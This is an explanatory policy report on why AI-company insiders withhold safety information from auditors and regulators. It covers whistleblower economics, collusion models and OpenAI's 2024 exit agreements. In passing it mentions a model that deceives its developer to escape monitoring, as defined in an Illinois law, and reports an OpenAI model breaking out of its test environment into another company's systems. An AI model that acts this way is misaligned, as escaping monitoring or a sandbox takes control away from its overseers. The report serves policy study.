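# Why AI Company Insiders Withhold Information from Auditors and Regulators, and How the Law Can Protect Those Who Disclose

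## What insiders know and how information fails to reach auditors and regulators

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) know much more about their systems than outsiders do, because they train the models, run the safety tests and keep the records. Auditors and regulators check this work from outside. An auditor, hired by the company or appointed by law, examines a company's systems or practices. A regulator is a public authority with legal power to demand information or enforce rules. Both learn much of what they know from insiders, meaning employees, former employees, contractors and outside testers who have non-public knowledge of an AI system or of how a company develops it. Withholding means failing to pass on relevant information, even if nobody lies.

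The problem matters most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Each law has its own definition of the term. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), for instance, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 (2025) relies on frontier developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and on government bodies to verify it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this division of labour in *Trust but Verify*, but add that California still has to strengthen the system of outside evaluation that verification depends on.

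### What insiders can see

AI developers usually have more than one model. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a company may at any moment be running several checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training), research models, variants for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An audit of the flagship product can therefore be accurate and still miss the company's riskiest system.

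Some of those systems never leave the company. Staff often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let a model change experimental code or start training runs. When a company releases a model, users complain, researchers probe it and competitors analyze it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal use produces none of these signals. Outsiders therefore learn of it only if the company or someone in it tells them.

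Insiders also know which safety tests the team ran, which ones it skipped to meet a launch date, and who objected. They may know that the company guards its public service well but keeps its model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, on poorly guarded machines. Someone who reads only the published results usually cannot tell what conditions a test was run under or whether the company softened a bad finding. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" across the industry and named data acquisition, security practices and pre-release testing among the areas where information is scarce.

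No single insider sees all of this. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) say the main information gap is between the people who carry out a company's safety rules and practically everyone else, including senior management and the board. An executive can therefore give a regulator wrong information while believing it is true.

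### The path of a failed safety test

Suppose an engineer tests an unreleased model, and it gives detailed help with making a biological weapon, which its safeguards should have blocked. Frontier developers typically handle such a result in two stages, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) from their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. An internal team first checks whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. If it has, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

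A failed test result can go no further than the engineer who ran the test. Tests of AI models are noisy, and a small change in the wording of a request or in the model's settings can turn a failure into a pass. The engineer may reasonably suspect a fluke, run the test again, and keep only the second result.

If the engineer does report the failure, a manager has to fit it into a summary of many other tests. The release date can influence what the manager writes. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early. Under that pressure, the manager may describe the failure as "some variation between runs" or leave it out of the summary.

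For executives and lawyers, a written record carries another risk. Homewood and colleagues note that a review showing that a company knew of a danger and did not respond may help establish negligence in a later lawsuit. This gives the company a reason to fix the model, but also a reason to avoid discussing the danger in writing. Lawyers may oversee which documents a reviewer receives. In many jurisdictions, a company that hires a law firm as its reviewer can gain legal privilege over the findings, so it need not hand them over in court.

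An auditor may never see the result, because the contract may cover a different version of the model or the company may leave the file out of what it shares. Auditors can also interview staff. Employees may hold back from a reviewer, but Homewood and colleagues also cite research in which employees told reviewers about problems they had kept from their own management. Even an auditor who learns of the failure may be unable to publish it, since developers often have a large say over the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses their non-public information.

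The Illinois amendment requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. The definition covers certain events that cause death, injury or catastrophic damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, so the engineer's failed test is not an incident. The test should still appear in two documents that the company writes: a summary of the risks of internal use, which normally goes to the state every three months, and a public report when the model is released. Kwon and Casper observe that under similar laws in California and New York, regulators receive summaries of internal risk assessments without the underlying test data and have no independent technical means of checking them. The company's account may be accurate and still reduce the engineer's test to half a sentence.

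### Four forms of withholding

Information can fail to arrive in four ways, which differ in how easily an outsider can notice them.

- Silence: the engineer or the company knows about the failed test, nobody asks, and nobody tells.
- Omission: someone gives an account of the testing and leaves the failure out. Regulators accused the robotaxi company Cruise of this after a crash in 2023.
- Refusal: an auditor or regulator asks for the test logs and the company or the employee declines.
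- Not creating a record: nobody writes the result down, so a later request for all relevant documents turns up nothing.

Refusal is the easiest form of withholding to deal with, because the person who asked knows that something is missing, and an auditor can report that the evidence was insufficient. An omission comes to light only when someone compares the account with another source. Where no record exists, the people who were present are often the only source left, so an auditor needs ways to get candid answers from them.

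The decision to withhold may also be made by a company's managers or lawyers, or by an individual engineer. An engineer who keeps quiet without being ordered to is self-censoring. One kind of withholding can happen without the other. A company may invite an auditor in and want full answers, while its engineers fear that frank answers would hurt their careers. Or managers may hide a result and an engineer may report it anyway. This is whistleblowing, which means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger, inside or outside the organisation, to someone able to act on it.

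Lawmakers have a different tool for each case. A disclosure duty obliges a company or a person to report specified facts without waiting to be asked. An anti-retaliation law forbids harming someone's job, pay, equity or reputation because that person made a report, and gives the victim a remedy. Neither can replace the other, because a duty on the company does little about a result that never reached its managers, and protecting an engineer from retaliation does not require anyone to keep logs.

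Contracts make the two decisions hard to separate. A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), forbids sharing a company's non-public information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even when the criticism is based on public facts. The company drafts these terms, but each signatory has to guess what they cover. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may fear breaching their contracts even when they talk to a reviewer the company has engaged.

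### What an auditor can ask and what a regulator can demand

Most AI audits are voluntary. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, a few developers accounted for most of the auditing, under confidential, individually negotiated contracts, and that most outside evaluators could only send a model inputs and read its outputs, as any customer can. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) similarly reports that evaluators typically get limited access, technical information and time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, defends some limits. It says developers bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to give meaningful results, and provide only the minimum information necessary.

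Access has since widened for at least one tester. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Progress Report* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they use them. This access still required the companies' agreement. Testers can also depend on companies financially. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents, OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of free model use, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). This support does not show that the findings were lenient, but OpenAI could have made the investigation harder by withholding it.

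How much an auditor must take on trust depends on the depth of the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks or months examining several versions of a model and some internal documents, and conduct a few interviews. The next level adds test logs, governance records and interviews across departments. Audits at these two levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch deception. The upper two levels are meant to catch deception as well, but they were not yet feasible when the proposal appeared in January 2026.

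Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" and forbids tying the fee to the result. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) makes clear that the auditor checks only whether a company follows its own published safety framework. An audit could therefore miss a danger that the framework does not mention. California has instead passed laws that set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a state register of AI auditors, as reported in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

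A regulator may be able to compel a company to provide information. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 91*, applicable since 2 August 2026, the European Commission can request documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. Providers that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined (Orrick, 2024). If the information is insufficient, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*).

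Kwon and Casper point out that a regulator can use these powers only if it knows what to ask for and whom to ask. Their example is a bill in the US Congress that would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights. The department could send that demand only to a company it already knew to be covered, and a model that never leaves the company gives outsiders no sign that it exists. New York requires large developers to register, which identifies the companies but not the models they run internally. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement in California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Even a strong legal power may therefore go unused until an insider tells the regulator where to look.

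### Legitimate reasons for confidentiality

Some withholding is justified. Developers have trade secrets to protect, and a thief who copies a model's weights can run it without its safeguards. At least two frontier AI companies have already lost research secrets to theft, according to Brundage and colleagues. Companies also withhold details of how someone might use a model to make biological or chemical weapons, because publishing them could help someone do so. Test logs and incident files may hold personal data about users who never agreed to let an auditor read them. Every additional reader adds some risk. Homewood and colleagues think a reviewer is unlikely to leak information, but they cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

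These are mostly reasons to control who sees information and how, and weaker reasons to withhold it from every auditor and regulator. The Illinois amendment accordingly lets a developer limit auditors' notes and copies and require them to read documents on its premises. The developer may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as fully as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Without a rule like this, outsiders cannot tell whether a redaction protects a secret or spares the company embarrassment.

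### The groups of insiders

Insiders differ in what they know and in what speaking can cost them.

| Group | What they typically know | What they can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Internal models, test results, skipped steps and disputes in their own area | Job, promotion, equity, and for some foreign staff the right to stay in the country |
| Former employees | The same, up to the day they left, but often without documents to prove it | Equity they still hold, references, and money if the company sues over a contract |
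| Hired contractors | One project or system, sometimes in great detail | The current contract and the next one |
| Data workers, who label examples and rate model outputs | Their instructions, and the material that goes into training | Their next assignment, often from an outsourcing firm |
| Outside testers | How a model behaves before release, and sometimes internal documents | Access to the next model, fees and good relations with the company |

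Equity, meaning shares or rights to shares given as pay, matters a lot to employees, who in a private company can often sell it only when the company allows. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. They add that dismissed staff whose visas depend on their employer may have to leave the country before a court hears their case.

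Reporting dangers is part of the job for safety researchers and for red-teamers, who deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses. An employer can therefore argue that a report was ordinary work and that whistleblower law does not protect it. Other employees are not covered at all. The Illinois amendment defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which seems to leave out a product engineer who happens to discover a failed test.

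An outside tester can be both an auditor and an insider. When METR's staff audited the four companies' internal models, they learned non-public information that they too could withhold because of contractual duties or fear of losing access. Ganz and Koch would therefore extend whistleblower protection to organisations that assess critical AI risks and to the people who work for them.

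## Theories of why insiders stay silent

An engineer who has watched a model fail a safety test may keep quiet even if nobody tells them to. Homewood and colleagues attribute such self-censorship to psychological, organisational and legal factors. They wrote about voluntary reviews, but the same factors could also keep staff quiet when a regulator interviews them. Most of the studies they cite come from auditing and other industries, so their explanations are hypotheses when applied to AI companies.

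The psychological factors are fear of punishment by managers or colleagues and doubt that speaking up will change anything. The organisational factors are pay and culture. Highly paid employees have reason not to upset their employer, and a workplace can develop a "code of silence", in which staff agree openly or tacitly to keep compliance problems to themselves. Homewood and colleagues cite an experiment on group dishonesty to argue that shared rewards encourage this silence, and suggest that a model's release or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward.

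Employees' legal worries go beyond confidentiality agreements. Several US authorities, including those that enforce export controls and consumer protection, may have power over a frontier developer, and an employee may not want to give them grounds for a case against the company. Employees may also be unsure whether the law protects them. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* describes an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether US law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body, since many serious AI risks are not yet illegal.

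A list of factors does not show how they combine. The engineer might accept a small risk of dismissal if she expected the regulator to act, but not if she expected nobody to read her report.

### The decision as a calculation

Suppose the engineer can report the failed test to a regulator. Her choice depends on six quantities:

- V is the value she puts on a fix, expressed as the largest sum she would give up to get it.
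- p is the chance that her report leads to action.
- q is the chance of retaliation.
- L is what retaliation would cost her.
- E is the value of her equity.
- d is the fraction by which her equity falls if the regulator acts on the report.

Reporting brings an expected benefit of pV. It also brings an expected loss of qL, because retaliation can follow whether or not the regulator acts. Her equity falls only if the regulator does act, so the expected loss there is pdE. She reports if pV is greater than pdE + qL. Dividing by p gives a threshold for V:

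V > dE + qL/p

The figures below are illustrative and describe no real company. The engineer holds $2 million of equity, which would fall by 10 per cent.

| Situation | q | p | L | She reports if V exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.2 | $1m | $1.7m |
| Retaliation is less likely | 0.1 | 0.2 | $1m | $0.7m |
| Retaliation is less likely and action more likely | 0.1 | 0.4 | $1m | $0.45m |
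| Starting point, but retaliation also costs her the equity | 0.3 | 0.2 | $3m | $4.64m |

The formula changes slightly for the last row. If retaliation takes away her shares, a fall in their price hurts her only when she escapes it, which has a probability of 1 − q. The threshold becomes (1 − q)dE + qL/p, or $0.14 million plus $4.5 million.

At the starting point, the fall in the share price accounts for only $0.2 million of the $1.7 million, and retaliation accounts for the rest. Equity therefore matters most in this example when the company can take it away. The *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) from AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, says that legislation does not explicitly protect equity, though courts have in some cases ordered employers to compensate for its loss.

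Fear of retaliation deters insiders more when they doubt that anyone will act. Halving p doubles the term qL/p, because the engineer runs the same risk for half the chance of success. An anonymous reporting channel can therefore make disclosure less likely. If it cuts q from 0.3 to 0.1 but also cuts p from 0.2 to 0.05, because the regulator cannot question an anonymous source, the threshold rises from $1.7 million to $2.2 million. The engineer decides based on what she believes, so a law she has never heard of does not change her estimate of q.

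The calculation leaves out several things. Reporting brings some burdens regardless of the outcome, such as a lawyer's bill or months of strain. A guaranteed cost of $50,000 would add $250,000 to the threshold when p is 0.2. Silence can also hurt her if the failure comes out later and investigators ask who knew. People who dread a small chance of losing their career will need a higher V than the formula gives. V also measures only what the fix is worth to her. The harm that a report prevents may fall almost entirely on strangers, so a report can be well worth making for society and still leave the person who makes it worse off. The law-and-economics paper *Whistle Blowing* derives a gap of this kind between private and social incentives in a formal model of the False Claims Act, a US law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government.

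### When many people know

Usually some of the engineer's colleagues also know about the problem and could report it. Everyone who knows wants it fixed but would prefer that someone else take the risk. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

Suppose N people know and one report is enough. If anyone reports, each of them gains v, but whoever reports also pays a cost c, which is smaller than v. A person who knew alone would always report. In a group of identical people who cannot coordinate, each stays silent with some probability s. For this to be stable, speaking and silence must be equally attractive. Speaking yields v − c for certain. Silence yields v unless all the others are silent too, which happens with probability s^(N−1). The two are equal when s^(N−1) = c/v, and the chance that all N people stay silent is therefore

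(c/v)^(N/(N−1))

If the harm to the person who reports is half the benefit of a report, everyone stays silent 25 per cent of the time in a group of two, 46 per cent in a group of ten and about 50 per cent in a group of a hundred. Each person's chance of reporting falls from 50 per cent to 7 per cent and then to 0.7 per cent across the same groups.

If the engineer in the first row of the table valued a fix at $3.2 million, she would report if she were the only one who could, because her threshold is $1.7 million. If the regulator acts, her equity falls by $0.2 million no matter who reported, so her net gain is $3 million. The regulator has a one-in-five chance of acting, which makes her expected gain from a report, v, $600,000. The expected cost of retaliation is $300,000, and it falls only on the person who reports. If a hundred colleagues are in her position, each has less than a one in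 a hundred chance of reporting, and about half the time nobody reports.

Real colleagues differ, and a larger group is more likely to include somebody who cares a great deal or has already resigned, which can outweigh the effect of waiting for others. The same game also has stable outcomes in which one particular person always reports and everyone else relies on that. A company or a law can aim for this by making one named person responsible for reporting. If the regulator will not act on a single account, the problem is different, because the first person to speak needs to be confident that others will follow.

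### Collusion between the supervisor and the supervised

Insiders sometimes stay silent in exchange for something. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985 working paper; journal article 1986) models an organisation with three levels, in which a principal employs a supervisor to find out how well an agent is working. In AI auditing, the principal could be a regulator, the supervisor an auditor and the agent a developer. Inside a company, they could be the board, the head of safety and a team that builds models.

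In Tirole's example, a production engineer supervises a worker by checking a sample of the worker's output for faulty pieces. If the principal can see every reward that passes between the two, it can get honest reports cheaply by paying the supervisor a fixed wage, because the supervisor then gains nothing by lying. But if the worker can secretly reward the supervisor, they can collude. The principal wants to pay the worker less when there are more faults, so the supervisor can report fewer faults and share the worker's extra pay. In the most extreme version, the principal sees only that the pieces have arrived, and the supervisor's reports are worthless at any wage. The principal can do better if it eventually sees some sign of true quality and ties the supervisor's reward to it. A dangerous capability in an AI model may give no such sign until there is an accident.

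Secret rewards are rarely cash, because cash leaves evidence. Tirole's examples include workers avoiding trouble for a lenient foreman, defence contractors hiring officials they have dealt with, and affection and respect. The two sides need not discuss these rewards if they expect to deal with each other for years, because each can count on the other to return a favour.

In Tirole's model, a long relationship between a supervisor and those it supervises makes collusion easier. Homewood and colleagues, however, count AI evaluation firms' existing relationships with developers as an advantage, because the firms have probably dealt with security concerns already and other companies may trust their results. To prevent collusion, Tirole expects organisations to move supervisors between posts, hire outsiders for short engagements and adopt impersonal rules that leave supervisors little discretion.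 Rotating evaluators would be difficult in AI because specialist evaluation firms still have limited capacity.

Tirole's evidence is suggestive at best. Some of it comes from the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of two French public bodies, where foremen mostly sided with their workers, and much of the rest is what Tirole calls casual observation. The model is also hard to test. Organisations that fear collusion design their rules to prevent it, so an investigator may find few cases even where the threat has shaped the whole organisation.

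*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends the model to include deals made before any inspection, in which the agent rewards the supervisor for not looking. It finds that the principal can ignore this possibility if supervision is cheap and likely to produce information. Many tests of frontier models are expensive and inconclusive, so that finding may not apply to AI companies. A head of safety could agree not to order a test that might embarrass the company, which would leave no failed result to hide.

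Companies in other industries try to guard against this with an internal audit team, which checks how they manage risk and reports to the board instead of to senior managers. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) recommends such a team and suggests that it could also receive whistleblowers' reports, but warns that senior management can capture it. In Tirole's terms, the team would then be in a coalition with the people it was supposed to check.

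### Pay that buys silence

In Tirole's model, the supervisor receives favours from subordinates. *Earnings Manipulation and Incentives in Firms* (Friebel and Guriev, 2004) instead studies payments from a chief executive to a subordinate who could expose a false report.

In this model, a company has two divisions, each of which earns either 1 or 0. The chief executive sees both results, while each division manager sees only their own. The chief executive owns shares that can be sold before the truth comes out, and so gains by overstating the company's earnings. Suppose one division succeeds and the other fails, but the chief executive plans to announce a total of 2. The manager of the failed division knows the total cannot be 2 and can threaten to tell investors, so the chief executive buys that manager's silence. If both divisions fail and the chief executive announces 1, neither manager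 can prove the announcement false, because as far as each knows, the other division may have succeeded.

The size of the payment comes out of a bargain between the two:

b = γs / (1 − γ(1 − s − h))

Here b is the payment, γ is the manager's bargaining power from 0 to 1, s is the fraction of the company that the chief executive can sell early, and h is the fraction they must keep. The payment rises with s and falls with h. In Friebel and Guriev's numerical example, γ is 0.5, s is 0.078 and h is zero, so b is about 0.072. The chief executive gains 0.078 from the false report. The payment is almost as large, but the company makes it, so the chief executive, with a 7.8 per cent stake, bears only that share of it.

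Shareholders can lose heavily from this arrangement. Managers work less hard when they are also paid for failure, and in the example the company's true value falls from 0.5 to 0.083. The original shareholders still prefer the arrangement if they plan to keep less than 65 per cent of the shares, because they can sell the rest at the inflated price.

Friebel and Guriev show that a contract signed in advance, with a bonus that depends on the short-term share price, buys a manager's silence just as a secretly negotiated bribe would, because the manager loses money if the truth comes out. Promotion can serve the same purpose, and so can lax supervision, since a manager who has been allowed to break the rules cannot easily accuse anyone else.

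For an AI company, the false report would be an exaggerated claim about safety instead of earnings. The model then implies that staff who can sell their shares soon have a reason to hide a problem until after the sale. That reason is much weaker if they must hold the shares for years, and they may even benefit from reporting early if a concealed danger would later ruin the company. At a private AI company, the temptation to hide problems should be strongest shortly before the company lets its staff sell.

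Companies also grant equity for innocent reasons. Friebel and Guriev themselves cite research that explains stock pay for ordinary employees as a way to retain them, and a different theory that boards granted options because they wrongly thought them cheap. Large equity grants at an AI company therefore do not show that anyone meant to buy silence, although the grants could still have that effect. Finance researchers have looked for this effect in stock option data.

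Friebel and Guriev illustrate their theory with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after inflating its earnings. Its top executives allegedly cashed in options worth between $35 million and $250 million each. Sherron Watkins, a vice-president, warned the chairman in a memo written on behalf of those who "didn't get rich over the last few years". The memo did not reach the public before the collapse. The case fits the theory, but Friebel and Guriev chose it for that reason.

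In Friebel and Guriev's model, stronger legal protection has a mixed effect. It makes a manager's threat to disclose more credible, so silence costs more and fewer chief executives find manipulation worthwhile. Those who still do it pay larger bribes and damage the company more. If an auditor finds the truth, the chief executive must bribe the auditor too, which is expensive because auditors face penalties of their own. Friebel and Guriev expect the bargain to break down more often in that case. The abstract of the published version, *Whistle-Blowing and Incentives in Firms*, puts more weight on the harm from whistleblowing itself, since the possibility of a bribe weakens managers' effort.

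### Why the whistleblower's motive matters

Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, found that the best policy depends on why employees report wrongdoing. They turned competing psychological theories of whistleblowing into rules of behaviour, then asked how severely a regulator should punish offenders and how readily it should follow up tips. In general, the best policy involved neither the maximum penalty nor routine pursuit of every complaint, even when pursuit cost nothing.

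Heavier penalties can discourage some insiders from reporting. If a heavier fine would cut the value of the engineer's equity by 50 per cent instead of 10, her reporting threshold rises from $1.7 million to $2.5 million, and she may decide to say nothing. The same fine might make reporting more appealing to a colleague with a grudge. Someone who mainly wants a clear conscience may report even if action is unlikely, so a more responsive regulator would hardly affect that person's decision. In Yehonatan Givati's model, the best size for a reward depends partly on how much the insider personally stands to lose by reporting.

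Whistleblowers often have more than one motive. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 well-known cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. At least 26 of the whistleblowers seemed to have moral reasons, at least ten had a grudge, and eight had some financial motive. Because people have an incentive to describe their own motives as noble, Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case.

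Little theory has been written specifically for AI. Beri and Baker know of only one other paper devoted to designing whistleblower policy for the AI industry, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), and describe its approach as more theoretical than their own.

### Loyalty, mission and divided knowledge

An insider may also stay silent for reasons that have little to do with money or punishment, such as loyalty to colleagues. The engineer may feel that she has betrayed her team as soon as she reports. Like the lawyer's bill in the earlier calculation, this feeling comes whether or not the regulator acts, so it deters her more when action is less likely. Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as relatively tight-knit, which could make the social consequences of reporting severe. Arce's *Corporate Virtue* uses evolutionary game theory to study conflict between an employee's own values and the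 organisation's. In its model, the extent of wrongdoing depends partly on what motivates the whistleblower.

Belief in the company's mission can also change what the engineer thinks a report would achieve. If she believes that her employer is more careful than its competitors and that a delay would let one of them build a dangerous system first, she may conclude that exposing the failed test would make the world less safe. Her V is then negative, so neither full protection from retaliation nor a promise of swift action, which she fears, would persuade her to report. New information about the company or its rivals might change her mind. The same commitment to safety can push another employee towards reporting, if they joined the company to prevent the kind of failure it is now hiding.

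Insiders can also stay silent because none of them knows enough to recognize misconduct. One team may measure what a model can do, a second may test its safeguards, and a third may write to the regulator. An engineer on the first team may know that the model failed a test, but not that the company told the regulator it passed.

Friebel and Guriev show how a company's structure can keep insiders from recognising a false report. Suppose a company has four units that all report directly to the chief executive. If every unit fails and the chief executive announces three successes, each unit's manager knows of only one failure, which is consistent with the announcement. If two supervisors each oversaw two of the units, either could see that three successes were impossible. Finding out more takes effort, and someone who sees a quarter of the business has less reason to start asking than someone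 who sees half. A false report is therefore easier to hide in a flat organisation. They also note that spy networks and criminal groups deliberately divide knowledge to limit what any one member can give away.

AI companies may have legitimate security reasons for dividing knowledge among employees, but doing so weakens each potential report. If the engineer's partial evidence gives her only a 5 per cent chance of prompting action, her threshold rises from $1.7 million to $6.2 million. One challenge of relying on whistleblowers, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), is making sure that they have enough information to report signs of a violation. In *AIs as Whistleblowers*, the blogger astrangeattractor argues that as AI systems take over research and development, employees may also lose the detailed knowledge they would need to report misconduct, and proposes giving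 the AI systems their own reporting channels.

### How evidence could refute these theories

Each theory makes at least one prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

| Theory | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | People report more when they expect less retaliation or more action | Reporting stays the same after people's expectations change |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Each person is less likely to report when more colleagues know | People report just as often in large informed groups as in small ones |
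| Collusion | Supervisors find fewer problems the longer they work with the same people | Fresh supervisors find no more than established ones |
| Bought silence | Companies that hide problems give staff more pay tied to the near-term share price | Honest companies of the same kind give just as much |
| Motives | The same penalty encourages some people to report and deters others | Everyone responds in the same direction |
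| Loyalty and mission | Some people stay silent even when reporting is safe and costs them nothing | Safe, costless channels bring out nearly everything |
| Divided knowledge | People who see across teams report more than equally senior people who do not | Breadth of knowledge makes no difference |

Some of these tests are hard to interpret. Researchers cannot use the number of reports alone to tell an honest company from one that has bribed everyone to stay silent, because in Friebel and Guriev's model nobody blows the whistle when the bribes succeed. Researchers need independent evidence that a problem existed, such as a later accident or a court case. Comparing long and short audit relationships can also mislead, since a company with few problems may have less reason to change its auditor.

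Beri and Baker's cases give the reporting threshold some support. At least 14 of the 30 whistleblowers had to overcome a fear of losing social standing, at least 13 a fear of retaliation, and at least 12 a doubt that anyone would act. The true numbers may be much higher, because the records were often unclear. Concern about harm to the organisation deterred only two, and was clearly absent in 25 cases. This seems to count against the idea that loyalty keeps people quiet, but it does not rule it out, because the sample includes only people who eventually spoke.

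## What contracts, pay and company policies show

If a company pays employees to stay silent, its contracts may show it. In May 2024, journalists obtained OpenAI exit agreements that made departing employees' shares depend on a promise not to criticise the company.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's employees often receive most of their expected pay as equity. They earn the right to keep it in stages, a process called vesting, and people in the technology industry tend to think of vested equity as theirs, like salary already paid. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed that departing staff could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign an agreement with confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses, or if they signed it and broke its terms. In the passages that Futurism quoted from Piper's report, the agreement forbade them to criticise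 OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed.

Five days after its first story, Vox published the documents. A termination letter gave people with vested shares 60 days to sign a release of claims, which is a promise not to sue, "in order to retain such Units". In two cases, employees had seven days to sign the papers, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one employee asked for another week, OpenAI's representative repeated the limit. Another was told that not signing "could impact your equity". In return for lifelong silence, people got only the shares they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer, called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

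Most former employees gave in and signed. One refused and sought legal advice, and OpenAI then threatened instead to exclude him from the share sales it organised.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, also refused. He wanted to remain free to criticise the company, although he was not yet sure what he would want to say. In a forum discussion, he estimated that the equity made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. By one account, it was worth nearly $2 million. Even after refusing, he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining.

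OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the clause. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the clause dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. NBC Los Angeles reported that OpenAI sent former employees a memo on 23 May promising not to cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. OpenAI also dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says that this freed most former employees. The exceptions were people with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

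If OpenAI never cancelled any shares, Kokotajlo kept the equity he had expected to lose. The threat could still have led others to sign, since they could not know whether OpenAI would carry it out.

How much OpenAI's leaders knew about the clauses is disputed. In April 2023 Altman signed the incorporation documents of the entity that handles employees' equity. These allowed OpenAI to reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero, and to choose who could take part in share sales. Kwon signed the termination letter. A signature on a long legal document does not prove that the signer read every clause, but OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge. In a 2025 court declaration, reported by Fortune (2025), former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov accused Altman of lying to employees about how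 much he knew. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and the declaration accompanied a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. Ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough, they argued, because these focus on illegal activity and many AI risks are not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

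1. No agreement may forbid criticism of the company over risks, and the company may not punish such criticism by interfering with vested financial benefits.
2. Current and former employees get a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. The company supports open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
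4. The company does not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The first principle would cover excluding people from share sales as well as cancelling their shares outright. The fourth is the most demanding for companies, though the signatories accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first try an adequate anonymous channel if one exists.

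Seven of the 13 signatories gave their names, and only one of those seven, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, was a current employee. The four signatories who worked at OpenAI at the time all stayed anonymous. This is what one would expect if current employees had more to fear than former ones, but the group is too small and self-selected to prove it.

In July lawyers for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that protects investors. The letter referred to a formal complaint that the whistleblowers had already filed, as ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports. Their law firm set out four alleged violations in KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). It alleged that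 OpenAI's agreements:

- forbade disparagement without an exception for reports to the SEC;
- required the company's consent before an employee gave confidential information to federal authorities;
- required employees to keep the agreements themselves confidential;
- made employees give up the financial rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

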